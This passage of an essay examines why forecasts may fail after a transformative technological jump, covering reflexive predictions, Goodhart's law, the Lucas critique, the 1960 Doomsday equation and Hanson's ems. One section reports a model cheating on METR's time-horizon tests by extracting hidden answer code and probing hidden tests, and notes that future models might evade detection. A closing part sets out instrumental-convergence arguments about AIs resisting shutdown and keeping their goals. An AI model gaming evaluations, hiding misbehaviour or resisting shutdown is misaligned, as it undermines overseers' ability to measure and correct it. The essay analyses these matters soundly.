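The calculation concerns the exact path of one ball. Someone who launches ten thousand balls can count how many are still between the disks after five bounces and expect nearly the same number from the next ten thousand launched in the same way. Weather and climate differ similarly. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Errors in a weather forecast grow until they are as large as the ordinary difference between one day's weather and another's, then stop growing because the weather has a limited range. The averages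 depend mostly on things such as the amount of sunlight, which a small error in today's wind speed doesn't affect. Climate scientists can therefore estimate how the averages would shift if the composition of the air changed, without predicting individual storms.

Averages help less when a small accident decides which of several lasting outcomes occurs. Suppose the table had two pockets, and a ball stayed permanently in the one it entered. A forecaster who knew that half of all balls end up in each pocket still couldn't predict where a particular ball would go. A capability jump may be like that single ball. If an accident of timing settles which government or company controls a new technology, and that control lasts, later averaging won't remove the accident's effect. Sandberg's question about whether transitions converge or diverge matters here too, since chaos does little harm to forecasts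 of the aftermath if most paths lead to the same outcome. Averages also fail if the jump changes the conditions that produced them.

AI Impacts also explains why some people are so much better than others at pinball even though nobody can predict the ball. Professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Similarly, people build dams to even out the flow of rivers. So a society with more powerful technology could become *more* predictable in the respects that its members care to control, at least if they agree about what they want.

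The pinball example proves that prediction can have a hard limit even when the rules are simple and completely known. Nobody knows the equivalent of the factor of five for a society, so we can't use the example to work out how far ahead a society can be predicted. That distance is presumably very different for birth rates and for coups.

### Forecasts that change the event

Unlike a pinball, people often react to forecasts about themselves. A *reflexive forecast* is one whose publication changes the event it is about. The philosopher Matthew Kopec defines the term slightly more broadly, as a prediction that has some causal effect on what it predicts, so his definition also covers a secret forecast on which a minister acts.

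Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and the attempts to escape the prophecy bring it about. Other forecasts defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each kind. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

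The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He believed that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. He thought this made forecasting social events different from forecasting natural ones. The same idea was a problem for Popper, who held that the natural and social sciences share one method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies it caused in his work.

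Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did the economist Herbert Simon in the same year. They distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. They then asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a figure that would still come true.

Suppose a trusted agency publishes a probability p that a bank will fail this year. The higher the figure, the more money depositors withdraw, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. If the agency publishes 0.1, the true probability rises to 0.16. If it publishes 0.16 instead, the true probability becomes 0.196, so the forecast is still too low, but by less. The agency can find the figure these forecasts are approaching by solving p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. If it publishes 0.25, the true probability is also 0.25,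 so the forecast is correct after everyone has read it.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one such figure exists whenever the reaction is continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, and bounded means that the outcome stays within fixed limits. Suppose the forecast is a probability p, and let R(p) be the true probability after the agency publishes it. If the agency publishes 0, the true probability cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 1, the true probability cannot be higher. So R(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1. If it changes without jumping, it must equal zero for some p, where the forecast matches the true probability.

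This refutes the claim that a public forecast must always invalidate itself, but it doesn't give the forecaster the right figure. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know in full how people will react to the announcement, including how far they will believe it. A correct forecast might exist without anybody ever finding it. This is a serious difficulty here because nobody has seen how people react to forecasts after a transformative jump in technology.

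There may also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With enough trackers, a published failure probability of either 0.05 or 0.95 might prove correct. A forecaster who can choose between them is partly choosing what happens. Even when only one forecast is correct, publishing it can make failure more likely. In the first example, the bank would fail with a probability of 0.25 after the accurate forecast, but only 0.1 after an inaccurate forecast of zero.

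Reflexivity also makes it harder to learn from a forecaster's record. By acting on a forecast, people can make a false theory's predictions come true or prevent what a true theory warned about. The calibration test described earlier would still show whether the forecaster's probabilities matched events, but a good score would no longer show that the forecaster understood the causes.

### When the reaction jumps

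Grunberg and Modigliani's result depends on continuity, but people often act on thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors, who often decide which students need extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability falls below a fixed level. Suppose a student has a 0.8 chance of graduating with help and a 0.2 chance without it, and the school helps only if the published prediction is below 0.5. Publishing any figure below 0.5 makes the true chance 0.8, while publishing 0.5 or more makes it 0.2. No published figure is correct, although anyone who knows the rule can work out privately what each announcement would lead to.

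Researchers disagree about how often reactions jump like this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors, including Richard Henshel, think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. Each depositor either withdraws his money or leaves it, but different depositors panic at different figures, so a large population may smooth the jumps out. The response of a single government that acts at a fixed threshold is not smoothed in this way. J. S. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) identifies a further problem in a model of trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

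Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get round the jump at 0.5 by randomising. The school could publish a figure just below 0.5 for half of its students, chosen at random, and exactly 0.5 for the rest. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second then graduated, the forecasts would be about right on average but badly wrong for each group. Perdomo proves that forecasts of this general kind can be found efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. The methods learn by repeatedly publishing a forecast and observing the outcome, and their error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because they need many rounds, they suit a school with thousands of students but are little use for a capability jump that happens once.

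He also shows that such a forecast can be useless. In his example, the true probability of an event is 0.01 above the published forecast if that forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it can pass demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in what happens. A forecaster who always announces 0 is almost always right, because the announcement itself lowers the true probability to 0.01.

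### A proposal to forecast the whole planet

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, August 2026) proposed a forecasting system large enough for these problems to affect everyone. People, institutions and AI systems would register forecasts, and large simulations would combine them into "predicted worlds" that anybody could search. One sample query is about the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. The platform would return a most likely future, probability ranges and alternative scenarios. Because weather is chaotic, the ranges for a single evening that far ahead could hardly be narrower than the usual spread of July weather. Zhang and colleagues model the system on ensemble weather forecasting, in which forecasters run dozens of simulations from slightly different starting conditions and use new observations to narrow the spread. They acknowledge that societies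 are harder to simulate, because people react to predictions and because errors grow.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to change the events they predict, becomes more dangerous as the platform succeeds. If the public trusts a gloomy forecast, people may make it come true by panicking, rushing for resources or giving up. If governments adopt forecasts as targets, people may change their behaviour and make the forecasts wrong, and repeated failures would reduce trust in the platform. They suggest wording forecasts as conditionals ("if no action is taken, then ..."), showing several scenarios side by side, and governing the platform so that no company or state controls it. They also want competing versions, outside audits and a right for users to take the data and the rules with them if they leave. They admit that nobody has run a self-fulfilling system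 on this scale.

The conditional wording is probably the most useful of these, because a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can be true even if it prompts people to act. But once they have acted, nobody can check the forecast directly, which weakens the feedback the platform relies on. Showing several scenarios doesn't remove the reaction, because people may respond to whichever one frightens them most. Zhang and colleagues say that the platform's primary aim is to predict the future rather than to intervene in it. But if several forecasts would each come true once published, someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, and that choice is an intervention.

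## Why patterns from before a jump may fail after it

People act on statistical patterns as well as on published forecasts. If a government notices that two quantities move together, it may try to control one by changing the other, and the pattern may then stop holding. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists now call this *Goodhart's law*, though Goodhart called it a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

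Suppose a central bank finds that spending rises by about 1 per cent whenever total bank deposits do. To slow spending, it limits how fast deposits can grow. The banks don't want to lose customers, so they offer savings products that serve the same purpose but don't count as deposits. Deposits then grow slowly, but spending continues as before. The original pattern was real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, not coincidences that people mistake for patterns.

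Forecasts about the world after a capability jump also rely on patterns that depend on institutions, and a jump may change those institutions. But forecasters, unlike central banks, may not be trying to control anything, so it is unclear whether Goodhart's law applies to them.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a decision-maker who cares about a goal but can measure only a proxy for it, and picks whatever scores well on the proxy. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between goal and proxy can fail.

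*Regressional* failure happens because an imperfect proxy contains error, so the highest scores are partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in a test's scores, someone who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. This happens with or without a capability jump, and a forecaster who knows how noisy an indicator is can correct for it. The correction is harder if a few errors are enormous. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors do little harm. But if huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores a higher one can accompany a worse result.

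*Extremal* failure happens when extreme scores occur only in conditions where the old relationship does not hold. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than it does higher up, so a rule learned at low altitude fails above it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "change in regime". A forecaster can also fail by oversimplifying a relationship that is the same everywhere. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 0.01x² and all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 5. The straight line y = x is never wrong by more than 5 per cent in that range, but at x = 100 it gives 100 instead of 200. Extremal failure is the variant that applies most directly to forecasting across a capability jump, because a jump can carry a society into extreme conditions even if nobody is selecting for anything.

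*Causal* failure happens when someone's intervention changes the relationship they were relying on. A company that builds enough windmills in a windy valley will slow the wind. This matters for forecasts of what a policy will achieve during a jump, but not for forecasts by someone who only observes.

*Adversarial* failure happens when other people exploit the proxy for their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A jump could make this variant more common by creating new agents that are good at exploiting measures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how AI models come to score well on an imperfect measure without getting better. Its models were too weak to manipulate the measure on purpose, and the paper warns that its mathematical laws may not hold for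 models that can.

### The Lucas critique with numbers

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument is called the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

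Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in per cent. Surprises matter because a firm that sees the price of its product rise may think that demand for that product has grown, and hire more workers. If it knows that all prices are rising equally, it has no reason to hire.

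Suppose that for twenty years people expected inflation of 2 per cent, while actual inflation moved between 1 and 3 per cent. Setting πᵉ = 2 gives u = 6 − 0.5π. A statistician who ignored expectations would find that this line fits the data perfectly and that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. He would forecast that a permanent rise in inflation from 2 to 6 per cent would cut unemployment from 5 to 3 per cent. He would be right at first, while people still expected 2 per cent. But when they came to expect 4 per cent, unemployment would be 4 per cent, and when they came to expect 6 per cent, it would be back at 5, so the policy would have no lasting effect on unemployment. Lucas noted that real Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time but not the later shift in the curve.

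The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, each firm sees only its own price and has to guess how much of any rise is general. Its response is proportional to

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where τ² measures how much prices vary from one market to another and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, then θ is 0.8. If a new policy makes the general price level erratic and σ² rises to 16, θ falls to 0.2. An unexpected rise in prices then has only a quarter of its former effect.

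People's reactions can also make a policy more powerful than past data suggest. Earlier researchers had estimated a tax credit's effect on investment by assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to use it. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the one implied by assuming permanence. So a forecaster who accepts the critique cannot correct for it by lowering every estimate.

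A good short-term record does not show that a forecaster can predict the long term. Lucas agreed that economic forecasters did well over short periods, but he thought this was because they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. Suppose the true value of a coefficient drifts at random by about 0.1 each quarter. The latest estimate is a good guide to the next quarter, but after 100 quarters the typical drift is 1.0, which may be larger than the coefficient itself.

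### Three failures under one name

People often call any breakdown of an old pattern "Goodhart-style", but the phrase covers failures with different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. For example, people with more schooling have long earned higher wages, and a forecast based on this pattern could fail in three ways:

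- People act on the pattern. A government hands out diplomas to raise wages, and employers stop paying extra for diplomas.
- The forecast leaves the range of the data. Someone projects the earnings of people with forty years of schooling, although nobody in the data had more than twenty-five.
- The mechanism behind the pattern changes. Machines take over the work that schooling prepared people for, so employers stop paying for schooling, although nobody has tampered with diplomas or stayed at school longer than before.

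Only the diploma scheme is an example of Goodhart's own law. Lucas also started with governments that act on a pattern, but his reasoning applies to any change in the conditions people respond to, whoever causes it. He added that some patterns drift for reasons unrelated to people's expectations, such as the effect of technological change on production.

A forecaster's options depend on why a pattern might fail. Forecasters who worry that people will act on a pattern can look for indicators that nobody has a reason to manipulate. They can tell whether a forecast goes beyond the range of past data by comparing its conditions with those in their records. But a changed mechanism may not show up in the data until the forecast has already gone wrong. A capability jump can take society outside the range of past data and change mechanisms at the same time, so blaming Goodhart's law for the resulting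 failures wrongly suggests that a pattern is safe as long as nobody tries to exploit it.

### The Doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. The paper argued that humans might be different because they can communicate and work together, so that a larger population might grow faster. The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

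N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent.

This is nearly the same kind of growth as in Kremer's model of population and invention. If the exponent were exactly 1, 1/N would fall in a straight line and reach zero late in 2026, when N would become infinite. Each doubling of the population would take half the time remaining until then.

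The paper gave the date an uncertainty of about five and a half years and argued that the extrapolation was modest, since it went only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. The date was less certain than this suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
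|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

The formula did well for a long time. A bibliography kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 item in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the real population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had it ahead in 1994. The two curves were so close then that the crossover date probably depends on which population estimates one uses.

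The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. The formula sets it at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by 24ur, remarked that von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct. But total population reflects all past growth, so it stayed close to the formula for about thirty years after the growth rate peaked, and anyone who checked only the total would have thought the pattern still held.

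The main change was that people had fewer children. According to SciTechDaily, today's birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level. For most of history, better tools and more food had allowed more children to survive, so richer societies grew larger. In the twentieth century, families that grew richer and could expect their children to live increasingly chose to have fewer. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) says this broke the loop between population and technology, since more technology no longer meant more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop in another form by turning money into researchers. If so, accelerating growth could return without a higher birth rate.

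The equation therefore failed because the mechanism changed, not because anybody used it for control. It was also extrapolated far outside its data in growth rate, though by only 4 per cent in years. By 2020 the formula required the population to grow by about 14 per cent a year, nearly ten times its own figure for 1960. No country has ever grown at anything like that rate through births alone. If we take 5 per cent as a rough biological limit, the formula passes it in 2007. Someone in 1960 could have worked out that the pattern would break by about then, without knowing how or why.

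According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. He wanted people to control population growth, and the paper's forecast applied only if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a system that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate did roughly halve, but no such worldwide system caused this, and it would be hard to show that the paper helped prevent the outcome it predicted.

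### Tests that stop measuring

Forecasters who extrapolate progress in AI depend on tests of what AI systems can do, and in 2026 some of the best-known tests stopped giving clear results. METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters can plot these horizons against the models' release dates and extend the line.

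In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also submitted intermediate work containing code designed to expose a task's hidden tests. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust.

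The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Forecasters who assume that time horizons double at regular intervals could misplace this model by more than four of those intervals, depending on how they score cheating. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That seems sensible for one model, but people who use the trend to interpret unclear measurements can't then use those measurements to check whether the trend has ended.

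METR also described an indicator whose meaning could reverse. The model's misbehaviour was easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If METR saw much less misbehaviour in future models, it might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Coding tests have had related problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model passes a problem if its solution passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had serious flaws,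 such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so most of the remaining failures could have come from flaws in the test. Such flaws matter little when models solve only a fifth of the problems. This resembles the extremal variant, since the score was informative only in the middle of its range.

The answers had also leaked into the models' training data. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. The projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code, so this can happen even if nobody intends to cheat.

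OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. This happened on 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation was made, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). Some of the flaws made tasks too hard and others let incomplete solutions pass, so correcting for them could raise or lower a score.

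OpenAI builds models that these tests rank, so independent evidence is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate check of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. On that estimate, a model that neither guessed nor remembered the answers could score at most 76 to 85 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

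These failures are in measuring AI before any jump has happened, so they do not show that the world after one is unpredictable. Researchers can also write better tests, but forecasters need a long series of comparable scores, and each new test starts a new series.

### Looking for relationships that survive

Lucas's remedy was to look for relationships that hold under both the old policy and the new one. In the inflation example, the line u = 6 − 0.5π stops holding when the policy changes, but the effect of *unexpected* inflation on unemployment stays the same. A forecaster who knew the second relationship would have correctly predicted that raising inflation to 6 per cent would have no lasting effect on unemployment.

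The two relationships fit the old data equally well. Because expected inflation was 2 per cent throughout those twenty years, the forecaster could not have worked out which to trust from that data alone. He would have needed a theory, or data from a time or place where people expected a different rate of inflation. Economists can sometimes get such data by comparing countries with different policies, as Lucas had done in earlier work on inflation, but they cannot get data from after a capability jump that has not happened yet.

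Lucas also thought that forecasters could predict how people would respond to a new policy only if people understood the policy and the forecasters shared their view of it. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn what it is doing only gradually, and their behaviour in the meantime is hard to predict. A capability jump would probably create a similar problem, since neither the people living through it nor the forecasters would know what rules the new economy would follow.

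Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas's critique also applies to his own remedy. Roughly, the remedy treats each policy as a fixed rule that people expect to last. But if governments can change the rules, sensible people's behaviour under the current rule will depend partly on which rule they think may come next.

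Lucas expected one number in his inflation model, which measures how readily people shift work and sales from one period to another, to be reasonably stable over time and between countries "at a similar level of development". It depends partly on people's tastes and partly on technology, such as how easily firms can store what they make. A capability jump would change the level of development and could change the technology, though perhaps not the tastes. Anyone looking for an invariant, a relationship that holds both before and after the jump, would therefore have to explain why the new technology doesn't change it.

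A pattern that has lasted a long time can still fail. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noted that their population pattern had already lasted through several technological revolutions. They concluded with considerable confidence that technology, which had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, would do so for at least three more. Food production broadly kept up, but the population growth they had expected to accompany it began to slow within a decade.

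## Forecasting from physical limits, competition and stable goals

The laws of physics are the safest invariants to forecast from, since every machine will have to obey them. Competition and the pursuit of goals are less safe, because a new technology might change who competes and what they want. But a forecaster can learn more from them about how a society would behave.

### What no machine could do

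In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nielsen supposed for the sake of argument that machines had taken over every area people care about controlling, and asked what they still could not do. One of his examples was sending a signal faster than light. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could do that could also send messages into the past, and nobody has found evidence that this is possible.

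Some limits come with numbers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always turns at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a civilisation that captured all of its light and ran its computers at room temperature could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. It could exceed this limit by cooling its computers to 3 kelvin, which would let them erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy. Computers could also, in principle, avoid most erasure by working in steps that they can later undo.

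The bound is firm, but it leaves almost everything about daily life open. If running a human-like mind took 10¹⁶ erasures a second, which is only a guess, the Sun could power at most about 10³¹ such minds. That would rule out a population of 10⁴⁰, but not one of ten billion or zero.

Physical limits are more useful when combined with a growth rate. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and it would take about 44 doublings to reach the Sun's whole output. That would take 660 years if energy use doubled every 15 years, but less than four years if it doubled every month. So a forecaster can be confident that nobody in the solar system will keep doubling their energy use every month for a decade, just as someone in 1960 could have known that population would have to fall below von Foerster's curve.

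Nielsen also used an example from computer science called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of an enormous network of logic gates from a short description of it. A description of length n can specify about 2ⁿ gates. Computer scientists have proved that no method on an ordinary computer can keep the time required from growing explosively as the descriptions get longer. Working through 2²⁰⁰ gates one at a time, erasing one bit per gate, would take all the energy the Sun puts out in nearly 400,000 years. Nielsen wrote that quantum computers face the same barrier, which is probably true but unproven. The proof for ordinary computers applies to the hardest cases, and a machine running an economy might never need to solve one.

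People can discover limits like these without knowing what the future technology will be. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts known since the 1920s, so physicists could have found this limit about fifty years earlier. If the underlying physics is right, this is one of the exclusions that hold despite Popper's argument. But Nielsen admitted that his examples were not the most interesting constraints, and was not sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

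### Competition between copied minds

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) tries to predict a great deal about institutions. It assumes one new technology, the ability to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Hanson calls such a copy an *em*, short for emulation. He asks what standard economics and other sciences imply about a world full of ems, setting aside when they might arrive and whether they would be conscious.

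For example, he uses this method to conclude that most ems would earn little more than it costs to run them. Suppose an em's work sells for $10 an hour, while the hardware, power and cooling it needs cost $2. Anyone who runs another copy makes $8 an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down close to $2.

Ems might refuse to multiply like this. In *Age of Em Criticism*, a survey of early reviews, Hanson reports the education reformer Neerav Kingsland's suggestion that copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson replied that before the industrial era, an extra worker's labour was usually worth very little despite taboos against having children. Simple arithmetic also supports him. If 1 per cent of ems ignore the taboo and double their numbers every month, while the rest never copy themselves, the rule-breakers will be a majority after seven months. The taboo can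 therefore hold wages up only if somebody can enforce it on everyone.

The book also gives many numerical estimates. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, compared with about 15 years for the world economy today, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. He expects most ems to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. A body that felt natural to control at that speed would need to be about a millimetre tall, because limbs a thousandth as long can complete a movement in a thousandth of the time.

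The speed of light would give fast ems a strong reason to crowd into cities. Suppose people notice a delay in conversation once it reaches a tenth of a second. An em running 1,000 times faster would notice a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Since a signal has to go there and back, two such ems would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay.

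Some of Hanson's estimates are much less precise. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes how he estimated the slowest speed at which ems would run. Slowing an em down reduces the processing it needs but not the memory that stores it, so below some speed, slowing it further saves little. He estimated that speed from the present ratio of hardware costs to memory costs, which have fallen at roughly similar rates. Even if the ratio stays fixed, his estimate ranges from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, a factor of a hundred million.

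The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), called the growth estimate the book's "single craziest claim". One of Hanson's arguments for it starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if it could make the other half equally fast, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times longer. Caplan objected that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. This is a good objection to the printer argument, because copying can go no faster than the slowest essential part allows. If one component comes from a factory that takes two years to build, having the other parts ready in a week makes little difference.

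Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument before earlier accelerations, and noted in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates had twice jumped by more than a factor of fifty. Caplan answered, again on Econlib, that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it wasn't designed for. Even if ems did appear, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling. The earlier jumps are good evidence that bottlenecks can be overcome, but they don't show that these ones would be overcome within weeks. Caplan's estimate still seems far too confident, because jumps of this kind have happened twice.

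Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson answered that most of the details hardly depend on the ems' personalities. He seems to be right about wages, which depend only on cheap copying and competition. His forecasts of how ems would spend their leisure or choose their mates are more open to Caplan's objection, because they depend on who gets copied and how much freedom the copies have.

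Alexander feared that competition would go further, with developers removing ems' interest in sex and in everything else except the task in front of them. Hanson quotes this prediction in *Alexander on Age of Em*, but thought it underrated ordinary human traits. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds find hidden problems, and love helps people maintain useful relationships. But one reader pointed out that if a developer made just one em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. Developers would then have a strong incentive to keep altering ems, and the changes might accumulate.

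Hanson and Alexander both assume that competition will favour productive minds, but they disagree about what a productive mind is like. In a 1998 post, Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might support one of the simple predictions people could still make about posthumans. If so, the prediction is like expecting to lose to a stronger chess player even though you can't predict their moves.

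Ems also may not be the technology that arrives. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson noted that some technology enthusiasts thought ems too slow and inefficient to matter beside the superintelligence they expected soon. He later wrote that the next great change in growth might come from ems or from "more alien forms" of AI, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. The wage argument would still apply to any worker that people can copy cheaply, but the parts of the book based on human psychology would not. More broadly, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that people understand human societies well enough to make meaningful predictions about posthuman ones. Hanson answered that economists already apply their theories to past and distant societies with different technology, which is true, but those societies were all human.

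### Aims that different goals share

Forecasters may be able to predict some of a powerful agent's behavior without knowing its final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. A machine built only to play chess, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate aims because those aims help with almost any goal. His list included staying in existence, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources.

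It also included keeping one's goals unchanged. An agent that wants to protect forests can expect to protect fewer of them if it later wants something else, so it has a reason to prevent that change.

The claim can let a forecaster make a fairly confident prediction about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. Suppose it is equally likely to have any one of ten goals, and nine of them would lead it to collect as much energy as it could. The forecaster can then say with 90 per cent confidence that it will do so. Bostrom had made a prediction of this kind in 1998, when he expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics limits how fast the colonisation could spread, and the usefulness of resources gives a reason to expect it, but neither is enough to predict what the colonists will build.

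The prediction depends on which goals are considered. An agent that wants to finish one small task and then switch itself off has little use for extra resources. An agent surrounded by stronger rivals may do better by leaving their property alone. The argument therefore applies best to agents with open-ended goals and the power to act on them, and it does not show that people will build such agents. Bostrom also warned that these shared aims don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since it may pursue them by means people have not thought of.

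### A few tracks for the future

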